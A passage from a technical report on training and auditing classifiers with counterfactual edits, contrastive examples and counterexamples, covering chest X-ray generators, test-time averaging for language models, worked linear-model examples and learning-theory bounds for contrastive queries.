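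That makes the choice of generator for the audit important. Every generator leaves traces in its images, and a classifier trained on those images could learn to recognise the traces. If the same generator also made the audit images, the classifier might give steady answers because it recognised that generator's edits, while still relying on the view in real X-rays. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF to make the training copies and another for the audit. They adapted only the transformation T in the training version, and also the encoder and decoder in the audit version. This is a sensible precaution, but the two versions share a design and learned from the same collection, so they may share some errors. A different kind of generator would make a stricter test.

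Both uses become less reliable if switching the view also changes the disease. In a test of RadCF, the switch produced the intended view 99.6% of the time, but a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the new images. Some of the mismatches must be that classifier's mistakes, since its AUC on real images was between 0.81 and 0.86. If an edit erases the fluid during an audit, a classifier that correctly relies on the fluid will change its prediction and look biased. In training, the same edit produces an image labeled "effusion" that shows no fluid, which teaches the classifier to ignore the evidence it should use.

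### Averaging over versions of the input

Many people who use a language model cannot retrain it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and varies the spurious feature in each input as it arrives. Suppose a model has to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and it relies on gender. An editor writes one version of the biography about a man and one about a woman, the model classifies both, and the method averages the answers.

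Let r be the relevant content of a text x, here the description of the work. Let xₛ be the version of the text in which the spurious feature has the value s, and M(xₛ) the model's probability that the label y is 1. The prediction is

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(xₛ)

where the weights wₛ(x) are at least zero and sum to 1. Matton and colleagues prove that with the weights

wₛ(x) = P_train(s | r)

the average equals P(y = 1 | r). This is the most accurate prediction among those whose error stays the same however the link between the spurious feature and the label changes. Each version counts in proportion to how often its value of the feature accompanied that content in the training data.

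The proof assumes that the editor changes only s, that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, and that only the link between feature and label differs in later use. Then M(xₛ) is P_train(y = 1 | r, s), and by the law of total probability

Σₛ P_train(s | r) P_train(y = 1 | r, s) = P_train(y = 1 | r)

For example, suppose half the training biographies are of paralegals and half are of attorneys, and women make up 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys. In one biography, the description of the work by itself makes "paralegal" 80% likely. The model gives "paralegal" a probability of 98.7% when the biography is about a woman and 17.4% when it is about a man. With the correct weights of 0.77 and 0.23, these average to 80%.

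### Why the model does not reveal the weights

Someone who has only the model can't determine the correct weights from its two answers, 98.7% and 17.4%, because other training data could have produced the same answers. Suppose paralegals made up 90.5% of the biographies, and women made up 99.7% of the paralegals and half of the attorneys. If the description of the work provided the same evidence as before, the model would give the same two answers, but the correct weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, and the correct average would be 97%.

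Unlabelled biographies collected once the model is in use can't show which case applies, because they don't include the occupations and the proportion of women in each job may have changed since training. The method is meant for situations where that proportion changes.

Equal weights avoid the question. In the example they give 58%, which is too cautious but on the correct side. Matton and colleagues show that any fixed weights rank texts in the right order, provided that the feature and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. Changing the value of the feature then shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount:

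log[M(xₛ) / (1 − M(xₛ))] = log[P(y = 1 | r) / P(y = 0 | r)] + λₛ

The constant λₛ depends only on s, so the average always rises when P(y = 1 | r) does.

The weights can also come from the language model, which assigns a probability to any text. If the model has learned both the training texts and their labels, and both versions read equally naturally, it should assign a higher probability to the version that fits the training data better, and the ratio of the two probabilities should give the right weights. Matton and colleagues check a batch of unlabelled texts for signs that these conditions fail, and fall back on equal weights if they find any.

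### Comparison with balanced fine-tuning

The experiments covered six open models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models chose between attorney and paralegal. In the other, they judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, with a sentence added at the end giving the user's opinion. In the training data, the user called 95% of the wrong solutions incorrect, but only 5% of the correct ones. The test data reversed this association. The balanced models were trained on data in which the opinion or gender was unrelated to the label, and they received unedited inputs.

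| Task | What the model learned to predict | AUC, unedited input | AUC, averaged | AUC, balanced model | Accuracy, averaged | Accuracy, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | texts and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Mathematics | labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Occupation | texts and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 84.8% | 85.5% |
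| Occupation | labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 86.8% | 86.3% |

An AUC near zero means that the model followed the opinion almost every time. For occupation, averaging did about as well as balanced training, without any labelled data. For mathematics, averaging beat the balanced model in the first row, possibly because the estimated weights carry some information about the label. But that balanced model was weak, and the balanced model in the second row did better than any averaged model. In the second row, averaging reached an accuracy of 52.1%, hardly better than guessing. Correcting how a model uses the opinion does not teach it to check a proof if it didn't learn to do so in training.

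Averaging also lowers performance when the association still holds. On mathematics problems where the opinions agreed with the labels, as they had in training, averaging reduced the AUC in the first row's setting from 0.961 to 0.725.

The mathematics edits were exact, because a program only had to replace the final sentence. For the biographies, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, rewrote the text, and a second model and several automatic checks rejected faulty versions. Some relevant evidence is hard to separate from gender. If a biography mentions the presidency of a women's bar association, the version about a man may omit it, which removes a good reason to answer "attorney". The program then averages predictions about two different careers, and neither the theorem nor equal weights can correct that. The tests on unlabelled texts detect only some of the errors that distort the weights. The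 experiment provides little evidence about biographies in which gender and relevant evidence are hard to separate, because the test set included only paralegal biographies that Claude Opus had managed to rewrite for both genders.

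## What each kind of example removes, compared on one small model

Contrastive examples and counterexamples can both stop a classifier from using snow to recognise wolves, but they affect its other features differently. This section illustrates the differences with calculations on an invented model small enough to solve by hand.

The model is the linear classifier from earlier, without the constant b. Its weights are the smallest that meet the margin condition y·s(x) ≥ 1. The label is +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. Every feature is also +1 or −1, and in the original photographs every feature equals the label.

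### One relevant and one spurious feature

With a weight w₁ on the animal's build and w₂ on snow, the original photographs require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the classifier learns ½ and ½. A contrastive example turns a wolf into a husky and leaves the snow, so x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and y = −1. The margin condition for this copy is

−(−w₁ + w₂) ≥ 1, or w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

CAIPI's counterexample, the same wolf without the snow, gave the same condition, so adding either copy changes the weights to 1 and 0. This happens because the husky in snow and the wolf on grass have opposite values for both features and opposite labels, and a linear classifier without a constant learns the same thing from an example and its opposite. The two methods differ only when there are more features.

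### A second spurious feature

Suppose every wolf photograph also has a source tag in the corner, like the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, and no husky photograph does. With w₃ as the weight on the tag, the originals require w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 1, and each weight is ⅓.

A contrastive example shows a husky with both the snow and the tag still in the picture:

w₁ − w₂ − w₃ ≥ 1

Adding this to the original condition gives 2w₁ ≥ 2, so the weight on the build must be at least 1. The smallest weights are (1, 0, 0), so the edit has stopped the model from using the tag, even though the editor never noticed the tag.

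A counterexample shows the wolf on grass, with the tag still in the corner:

w₁ − w₂ + w₃ ≥ 1

Adding the original condition now gives w₁ + w₃ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are (½, 0, ½). The weight on the snow is now zero, but the weight on the tag has grown from ⅓ to ½ because the build and the tag must supply the whole margin.

The table shows y·s(x) for new photographs in which some of the spurious features indicate the wrong animal. A positive number is a correct answer, a negative number is a wrong one, and zero is a tie.

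| Misleading features | Originals only | With a contrastive example | With a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
| Tag | ⅓ | 1 | 0 |
| Snow and tag | −⅓ | 1 | 0 |

The counterexample improves the classifier wherever the snow is misleading, but makes it worse when only the tag is misleading, because the snow used to help outweigh the tag.

Image networks show the same pattern. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested methods for removing spurious features on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a collection of images in which both the background and an accompanying object are spurious. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on others. They detected this by measuring accuracy separately for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both, groups much like the rows of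 the table.

A second counterexample, with the tag removed and the snow left in place, would bring the weights to (1, 0, 0). CAIPI's repeated rounds let a person make one, since the tag now supplies half the score and should be easier to see in the next explanation. The problem is more serious if the person stops after one correction, or if explanations don't show the second feature clearly.

### A second relevant feature

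The advantage reverses when two features are relevant and one is spurious. Wolves usually let their tails hang, while huskies often curl them over their backs. Let w₁ be the weight on build, w₂ the weight on tail and w₃ the weight on snow, each starting at ⅓.

An editor changes the build to a husky's, forgets the tail and labels the picture "husky". The label is still correct, since huskies sometimes lower their tails. The copy requires

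w₁ − w₂ − w₃ ≥ 1

and the weights become (1, 0, 0). The classifier has lost the snow, but also the tail. If a bush hides the animal's build, so that x₁ is zero, the score is zero even when the tail is in full view.

A counterexample with the snow replaced by grass requires

w₁ + w₂ − w₃ ≥ 1

and gives (½, ½, 0). Both relevant features remain, and the animal behind the bush gets a score of ½ in the right direction from its tail alone. A contrastive example would give the same weights if the editor changed both the build and the tail.

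### What the editor has to know

In general, suppose there are n features and the edit changes k of them. For a contrastive example, adding the conditions for the original and the copy cancels the weights of the unchanged features. The classifier then gives each changed feature a weight of 1/k and each unchanged feature zero. For a counterexample, the same addition cancels the weights of the changed features, which then get zero, while each unchanged feature gets 1/(n − k).

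| | Contrastive example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| What the editor must identify | every relevant feature | every spurious feature |
| What the classifier stops using | everything the editor left alone | everything the editor changed |
| Result of overlooking a feature | a relevant feature is lost | a spurious feature gains weight |

Unchanged features also get zero weight in the least-squares derivation for edited film reviews, as do changed features in the orthogonality argument for CAIPI. With real training sets, the weights seldom reach exactly zero, because the sets contain many different edits and few features are perfectly correlated with the label.

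Which kind of knowledge is easier to supply depends on the task. A birdwatcher can probably describe what separates two species but not every way their photographs differ. A medical expert may be unable to list all the signs relevant to a diagnosis but know that the hospital's name is irrelevant.

The rule also means that an editor can make useful counterexamples without identifying any spurious features. If a person marks all the relevant features and a program changes everything else, the copy has the same effect as a complete contrastive example. In the example with the tag, the program would change both the snow and the tag, and the weights would be (1, 0, 0).

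### Edits that go wrong

An edit can make only part of the intended change. The next table gives the weights on build and snow when this happens, again using the model with one relevant and one spurious feature. The contrastive copy is labelled "husky" in every row.

| Share of the change made | Contrastive example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | (4, −3) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Half | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
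| Three quarters | (1.33, −0.33) | (1, 0) |
| All | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A counterexample leaves some of the old reliance on snow only when the edit makes less than half of the change. Any incomplete contrastive example makes the classifier count snow as evidence for huskies, as in the earlier calculation for film reviews that lost their praise but gained no criticism. With weights of 2 for the animal and −1 for snow, the classifier still labels clearly visible animals correctly, but a mostly hidden wolf in the snow, with x₁ = ¼, scores −½ and is labeled a husky. A support vector machine that allows margin violations at a penalty would learn less extreme weights.

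Several incomplete edits may not correct one another. In the example with the tail, suppose one editor changes only the build, another changes only the tail, and each labels the result "husky". The smallest weights that fit both edited copies and the original are (1, 1, −1), so snow again counts towards huskies.

An edit can also change too much. If a generator turns the wolf into a husky and also replaces the snow with grass, the result is an ordinary husky photograph. It repeats the original condition w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, so the classifier learns nothing from it. If a program replaces the snow but also erases the wolf, training on the picture of empty grass labelled "wolf" gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

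The correct edit is sometimes unclear. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) consider rewriting an American text in British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject of the text should change with its location. They also doubt that even a fluent writer could turn a book review into a restaurant review without changing anything else. If editors make such decisions by intuition, it is hard to tell which features the training has removed.

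### Sensitivity and invariance

Feder and colleagues distinguish two tests of whether a classifier uses the right features. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the prediction stays the same. Training on contrastive examples prepares a model for sensitivity tests, and training on counterexamples prepares it for invariance tests.

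For example, a classifier might diagnose a disease from written records collected at several hospitals, some of which see far more cases than others. An invariance test rewrites a record in another hospital's style without changing the clinical facts. A sensitivity test keeps the style but changes the facts so that the patient no longer has the disease.

A classifier can pass one test and fail the other. The one with weights of ½ on build, zero on snow and ½ on the tag gives the same score with or without snow, so it passes an invariance test for snow. If an editor then changes the wolf into a husky but leaves the snow and tag, the classifier's score is zero, so it fails the sensitivity test. The classifier that lost the tail passes an invariance test for snow and a sensitivity test for build, but fails a sensitivity test in which only the tail changes.

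Developers can also train for invariance by penalizing different outputs for an original and its counterexample. In the linear classifier, the scores for a wolf in snow and on grass differ by 2w₂, so the penalty directly affects only the weight for snow, not the weight for the tag.

In the small model, snow is either present or absent, so one copy covers every case. Real backgrounds vary much more. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes the usual approach as adding copies for the other values the spurious feature can take. For the wolf, these would include sand, forest and water as well as grass. The paper also describes a case with text reviews where such copies don't produce a robust classifier.

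### Removing the animal or the background

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) tested two kinds of added image, separately and together. Both started from a box or outline a person had drawn around the object. One kind removed the object and filled the gap to match the background. The other kept the object and scrambled or replaced the background, which makes it a counterexample.

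Chang and colleagues call the images without an object "counterfactual", but they are closer to masked contrast examples, since removing a wolf doesn't produce a husky. Training adds the loss

−log(1 − P(y | copy))

where y is the original label. The loss is large when the network still answers "wolf" for a picture with no wolf in it. This is a stronger demand than that of Zaidan and colleagues, who only require the copy to score lower than the original.

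All three datasets test networks on unfamiliar backgrounds. In ImageNet-9, the test images combine an object from one category with a background from another. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and the test reverses the pairing. The camera-trap test photographs show wild animals at locations that were not in the training data.

| Added training images | ImageNet-9, accuracy | Waterbirds, accuracy | Camera traps, AUC |
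|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 76.1% | 0.702 |
| Object removed | 50.0% | 85.6% | 0.704 |
| Background changed | 53.3% | 80.7% | 0.708 |
| Both kinds | 54.2% | 89.6% | 0.723 |

Neither kind of example was better on every dataset, but using both gave the highest figure on each. The improvement on the camera-trap photographs is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the evidence there is weak. The method of filling the gap also differed between datasets.

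On Waterbirds, training on images with the object removed reduced accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings from 98.4% to 95.2%, while training on images with a changed background left it at 98.4%. On ordinary ImageNet-9 images, training with changed backgrounds raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the images with changed backgrounds also help by showing the network more pictures of the objects.

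A further measurement supports this explanation. Putting each object on a background from a particular wrong category raised the network's probability for that category by 10.1 percentage points when it was trained without added images, 9.2 when trained with changed backgrounds and 7.4 when trained with the object removed. The network trained on changed backgrounds was more accurate than the one trained on images with the object removed, even though the background influenced it more.

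When the program filled the gap with repeated pieces of background instead of using a generative model, accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell to 45.9%, below the result without added images. The program removed a rectangle instead of cutting along the object's outline, because a hole in the object's shape would have revealed what had been there.

Since the box separates the object from the background, a program can change everything outside it, including a tag in the corner that nobody has noticed. The box doesn't help with spurious features of the object itself, such as its colour. Chang and colleagues say their method could handle those too, but only if someone identifies them first.

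### Counterexamples made from rationales

The same approach works for text. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the words that justify a film review's label, then had a program change some of the other words. They call the results semi-factual examples, meaning "even if" cases. For example, one negative review would still be negative even if it had said "the hint at a scene was sad" instead of "the attempt at a scene was sad". In this report's terms, these are counterexamples.

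The program replaces 5% of the unmarked words, chosen at random, with plausible words that RoBERTa predicts for the same position. Marking the rationales took about three minutes per review, compared with the five minutes Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton reported for rewriting one. The annotators marked phrases of up to three words and skipped numerical ratings, because different websites use different scales.

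In a second step, the annotators check which words the trained model relies on. If it relies on an irrelevant phrase, such as the film title "Soylent Green", the program makes copies with that phrase replaced. If it ignores a relevant word, the program adds the sentence containing that word as a separate training example. This second correction helps because counterexamples alone never directly increase the weight of a relevant feature that the model ignores.

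The table compares RoBERTa's accuracy after training on these examples and on the contrastive examples by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton:

| Training reviews | Film reviews | Tweets | Film excerpts | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 originals | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50 originals, 350 counterexamples | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 originals, 700 examples from both steps | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
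| 1,707 originals | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,707 originals, 1,707 contrastive examples | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that their method beats hand-edited contrastive examples on all four kinds of unfamiliar text, but their experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of example fairly. On tweets, where the gap is largest, 50 unedited reviews already beat the contrastive set by 7 points, while 1,707 unedited reviews did almost as badly as that set. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on fewer film reviews keeps the model from fitting them too closely. On Amazon reviews, the two methods differ by 0.03 percentage points. A fair comparison would add an equal number of each kind of example to the same 50 reviews.

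The rationales' contribution is also uncertain. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.4 points lower when the program replaced words at random without protecting the rationales, but these differences are small compared with the variation across the ten runs. Measuring which words affect the model's predictions gives better evidence. After both steps, the rationales accounted for 57% of the model's sensitivity, compared with 43% for the model trained on 50 originals.

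### Deciding the label after the edit

So far, the editor has decided whether an edit should change the label before making it. This can fail when a program writes the text. Changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" looks minor but reverses the verdict. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) let a program edit first and determine the label afterwards.

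People label a small share of the edited texts, and a second classifier learns from these to label the rest. Its inputs are the original text, the original label and the edited text. It can learn, for instance, that inserting "supposed to be" often reverses praise. The generator concentrates on edits whose labels are uncertain.

Balashankar and colleagues report that when people labelled 10% of the edited texts, accuracy on edited test examples improved by 18 to 20% and errors on six datasets from other sources fell by 14 to 21%. These gains were comparable to those from labelling all the edited texts by hand. The result shows that correct labels matter, but not which kind of edit helped more, because the training set mixed both kinds.

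For images, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use the classifier itself to choose the edits. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated signals. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works in rounds:

1. A generative model edits each training image until the classifier's prediction changes.
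2. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the true label changed as well.
3. If it did not, the classifier was using a spurious feature. The edited image joins the training set with its original label, as a counterexample.
4. The classifier retrains, and the next round begins.

The teacher only needs to recognise the correct label, not list the relevant or spurious features. The generator has to find the spurious features by looking for changes that affect the classifier.

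Descriptions of the method differ on how to handle images whose true label did change. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the first version, adds them too, with the new label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, discard them because they usually resemble images already common in the training data.

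The small model suggests why. When build and snow both have a weight of ½, changing a wolf into a husky only brings the score to zero. To get a clear "husky", the generator also has to remove some of the snow, and if it removes all of it, the result is an ordinary husky on grass. This is a reason to discard contrastive examples that a generator made to change a biased model's answer, but not examples from a person who deliberately left the snow in place.

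Bender and colleagues tested the method on five collections. Each figure is the unweighted average of accuracy on the four combinations of label and spurious feature.

| Task | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | Best other method | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
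| Blond hair or not | gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of rat ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Growing follicles are usually larger, but the surrounding layers of cells define them. Covering part of the image would not remove the follicle's size, just as it would not remove the view of a chest X-ray, so it helps to edit the whole image.

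The teacher in most of these experiments was a model trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods received perfect labels for the spurious feature, which their own method did not need. But their teacher had been trained on data the other methods did not have, so the comparison does not clearly favour either side. They tested a human teacher only on the squares, where the person's judgements also improved the classifier. When a teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance.

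The generator was just as important. Three other generators failed on the tissue samples, leaving accuracy between 48% and 55%, and two of the three made no difference on the squares. If the generator doesn't find the spurious feature, the teacher never sees it and can't correct it.

Delzer and Bender later compared five correction methods under similar conditions, with few images and strong spurious correlations, and found this one the most consistently effective. Bender also led the development of the method, so the study does not independently confirm its effectiveness. Neither study trained the same classifier on equal numbers of contrastive examples and counterexamples.

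## How many labelled examples a contrast can replace

For simple rules, researchers can calculate the value of a contrastive example without training a classifier. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) count how many questions a learner must ask to identify a rule, with and without contrasts.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, the rules that might be correct, and works in rounds:

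1. The learner picks any input and asks for its label. This is a query.
2. An oracle, which is the theory's term for a source of correct answers, gives the label. It also returns a second input with the opposite label, which it selects by a rule that the learner knows.
3. The learner discards every hypothesis that gives either input the wrong label. It also discards every hypothesis under which the oracle would have returned a different second input.

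In the minimum-distance model, the oracle returns the nearest input with the opposite label. If several are equally near, the count is for the worst case, in which the oracle returns the least helpful one. In the proximity model, the learner also names a radius, and the oracle returns any input with the opposite label within that radius or reports that there is none.

The idea comes from program synthesis, where one program proposes code and another checks it and returns an input on which the code fails. If the checker always returns the smallest such input, the first program can be written to rule out every candidate that would have failed on a smaller one.

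The counts mean little unless the oracle selects the second input by a natural rule. Mansouri and colleagues show that an oracle free to choose any rule could use the second input as a code for the answer. With infinitely many inputs to use as codes, one query would always be enough.

### Thresholds and rectangles

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive up to an unknown threshold θ and negative above it. Without contrasts, the learner should ask for the label of the midpoint of the interval that could still contain θ. Each answer halves the interval, so its length after n queries is 2⁻ⁿ, and a guess in the middle is off by at most half of that. Getting within ε of θ takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, or nine if ε is 0.001.

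One query is enough to find θ if the oracle returns the nearest contrast. If θ is 0.63 and the learner asks about 0.2, the oracle answers "positive" and returns 0.63, the point where the label changes. There is no smallest number above 0.63, so in this model the oracle may return the limit. The labels alone would show only that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.63, but the learner can rule out 0.5 because the oracle would then have returned 0.5, and it can rule out every other value below 0.63 in the same way.

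The next case is a rectangle in k dimensions, such as the normal ranges of k blood measurements. An input is positive if every measurement is within its range. The distance between two inputs is the sum of their differences in each measurement. If there are two measurements with ranges 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.9, a query at (0, 0) returns the nearest positive input, (0.2, 0.3), and a query at (1, 1) returns (0.6, 0.9). These two corners determine the rectangle, and two such queries are enough in any number of dimensions.

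### Finding the features that matter

Contrasts can also reveal which features a rule uses. Suppose an input has m features, each present or absent, and the label is positive only if every feature in some unknown set is present. For the wolf photographs, the features might be a wolf's build, a hanging tail, snow and a source tag, and the rule might require the build and the tail. A learner without contrasts can start with all the features present and remove one at a time to see whether the label changes, which takes m queries.

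A learner with contrasts queries an input with none of the features. The label is negative, and the contrast is the nearest positive input, measured by the number of features that differ (the Hamming distance). That input has the build and the tail but neither the snow nor the tag, because any extra feature would increase the distance. If the rule can also require some features to be absent, a second query with every feature present identifies those.

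How much a contrast reveals depends on which photograph the learner asks about. If the photograph has all four features, the nearest negative example lacks either the build or the tail, so it reveals only one of the two.

The table summarises the results, leaving out constant factors in the logarithms:

| Rule | Labels only | Proximity model | Minimum-distance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 1 |
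| Rectangle in k dimensions | k log(1/ε) | between log(1/ε) and log(k/ε) | 2 |
| Unknown set of required features, out of m | m | log m | 1 |

The proximity model helps less because the oracle can return a distant contrast. To find a near one, the learner has to search for the smallest radius that contains a contrast.

### When the nearest contrast reveals nothing

Mansouri and colleagues then extend the last example with an extra feature that acts as a switch. The rule works as before when the switch is off, but every label is reversed when it is on. The learner knows this, so it could leave the switch off and learn from labels alone in m queries.

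However, the contrasts become useless, because flipping the switch in any query reverses the label and changes only one feature. No other input can be closer, so the oracle can always return this one, and the learner already knew its label. The number of queries rises from 1 to m. Adding such a switch has the same effect on any set of rules over features that are present or absent.

Mansouri and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat unnatural, but a similar case occurs in text. An editor who reverses the meaning of every sentence by inserting "not" makes very small edits that reveal nothing about the other words.

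Contrasts help little with some rules even when there is no switch. If the label depends on whether an odd number of the relevant features is present, changing any one of those features reverses the label. The oracle can change the same feature every time, so the learner needs at least m − 1 queries, compared with m from labels alone.

Decision lists, which are chains of "if, else if" tests on single features, are much harder. Even if the answer changes no more than twice along the chain, the learner can need at least 2^(m−2) − 1 queries for m features, or 262,143 for 20 features. In the hard cases, changing one or two features at the head of the chain reverses the label, so the learner gets no more information about the remaining features from the contrast than from one ordinary label.

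Nearest contrasts can also miss part of a rule. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) studies rules that accept a word if it contains the letters of a hidden pattern in order, but not necessarily next to each other. If there is one pattern, a single query about the empty word returns it.

No number of queries is guaranteed to be enough if there may be two patterns, whether the distance counts edits or compares length first. Suppose one pattern is the letter "a" and the other is a long run of b's. For words shorter than that run, the labels and nearest contrasts are the same as if "a" were the only pattern, so the learner can't tell whether there is a second one. The problem becomes manageable if all the patterns have the same length. With a distance that compares length first and then alphabetical position, the number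 of queries then grows with the square of the number of patterns.

The least helpful distance treats all other inputs as equally far away, so the oracle can return any input with the opposite label. Even these contrasts help when positive examples are rare. If exactly one of n inputs is positive, a learner that sees only labels may need n − 1 queries to find it, but one query with a contrast always reveals it.

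### A limit that holds for every distance

A better distance can't always solve the problem. Mansouri and colleagues derive a limit from an older model called self-directed learning. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) describes this model as one in which the learner chooses which input to label next until it has labelled them all. It predicts each label before learning the correct one, and is judged only by how many mistakes it makes.

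The number of queries a learner needs with nearest contrasts is at least half the number of mistakes that the best self-directed learner makes in the worst case. The proof uses a contrastive learner to build a self-directed one. When the contrastive learner queries a photograph, the self-directed learner predicts its label, making at most one mistake. It then predicts that photograph's correct label for the others, from nearest to farthest, until it makes a mistake. The photograph it gets wrong is the nearest one with the opposite label, and therefore the contrast. Each query thus leads to at most two mistakes.

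A self-directed learner can learn a threshold on a finite list of numbers with only one mistake, by going through the numbers in order and predicting "positive" until the first negative one. Other sets of rules force many mistakes in any order, and no choice of distance makes them easy to learn from contrasts. Some of these sets have a VC dimension of only 2, which means that the rules can produce every combination of labels on some pair of inputs but never on three inputs. VC dimension is a standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs, so a set of rules can require few random examples but many contrastive queries.

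The limit can also be far too optimistic. For decision lists, the number of mistakes grows at most with the square of the number of features, while the number of queries under the Hamming distance grows exponentially.

### Contrasts that miss the nearest point

An editor or a generator will rarely find the nearest possible contrast. In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) let the oracle's error depend on the query's distance r from the boundary between the labels. The contrast must have the opposite label but can be up to f(r) away from the ideal point.

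Under the model's assumptions, the noise function f never decreases as r grows, so queries near the boundary get better contrasts. This is plausible for edits, because a lukewarm review needs fewer changes to become negative than an enthusiastic one, so the editor has fewer chances to change something else.

Thresholds illustrate how much the noise slows learning. Let f(r) = r/10, and suppose the learner asks about the midpoint of an interval of length L. Let D be the distance between the query and the contrast. The threshold θ lies between them and is at most a tenth as far from the contrast as from the query, so it is within D/11 of the contrast. Since D is at most L/2, the new interval is no longer than L/22, compared with L/2 from a label alone.

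The next table applies the theorem by Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues to two noise functions and gives the number of queries needed in the worst case:

| Required error | Labels only | f(r) = r/10 | f(r) = r² | Exact contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 39 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

With noise proportional to the distance, the number of queries still grows like log(1/ε), but more slowly than with labels alone. With f(r) = r², it grows only like log log(1/ε).

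### Half-spaces

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as in a linear classifier. The learner has to find the boundary's direction and position. The line from a query to its ideal contrast is perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner draws its own boundary perpendicular to the line from the query to the contrast it received. If that contrast misses the ideal one by f(r) over a distance of r, the drawn boundary is tilted by at most f(r)/r radians.

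The ratio f(r)/r determines whether moving closer to the boundary helps. If f(r) = r/10, the tilt can be as large as 0.1 at any distance. If f(r) = r², the ratio is r, which shrinks as the query approaches the boundary. The speed-up theorem therefore requires f(r) ≤ r^(1+c) for some c above zero, so the noise must shrink faster than the distance. An editor who always makes some minimum error doesn't meet this condition.

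The inputs in this theorem are spread evenly over a ball of radius ½ in k dimensions. The learner queries the centre, then each contrast it receives. With f(r) = r², the first five queries are at most ½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536 from the boundary. If the noise shrinks roughly like r^p for some p > 1, the number of queries grows at most like log log(1/ε) + log k. With labels alone, it grows at least like (1/ε)^((k−1)/(k+1)), which is 1/√ε in three dimensions. If the learner knows that the boundary passes through the centre, one query with a contrast is enough, because any point very near the centre is also very near the boundary.

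Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues also consider random misses that average at most f(r). The expected number of queries needed to reach a given error stays about the same. But for thresholds, the average error after a fixed number of queries falls more slowly, because the error is usually small and occasionally very large. For half-spaces, the learner also can't check whether its error has fallen below ε.

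In all these results the learner chooses its queries, whereas the workers who edited film reviews started from reviews already in a collection. The theorem closest to their situation covers random inputs and a boundary through the centre. With f(r) = r², the number of pairs needed grows like 1/ε, whatever the number of dimensions. Standard bounds on the number of random labelled examples needed grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so contrasts help most in this setting when there are many features.

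### When the learner does not know the rule

Mansouri and colleagues say the assumption of a known selection rule is often too strong in practice, though it is realistic when the same people design both the learner and the oracle. Human editors don't follow one rule, as the differing revisions of the same film reviews showed.

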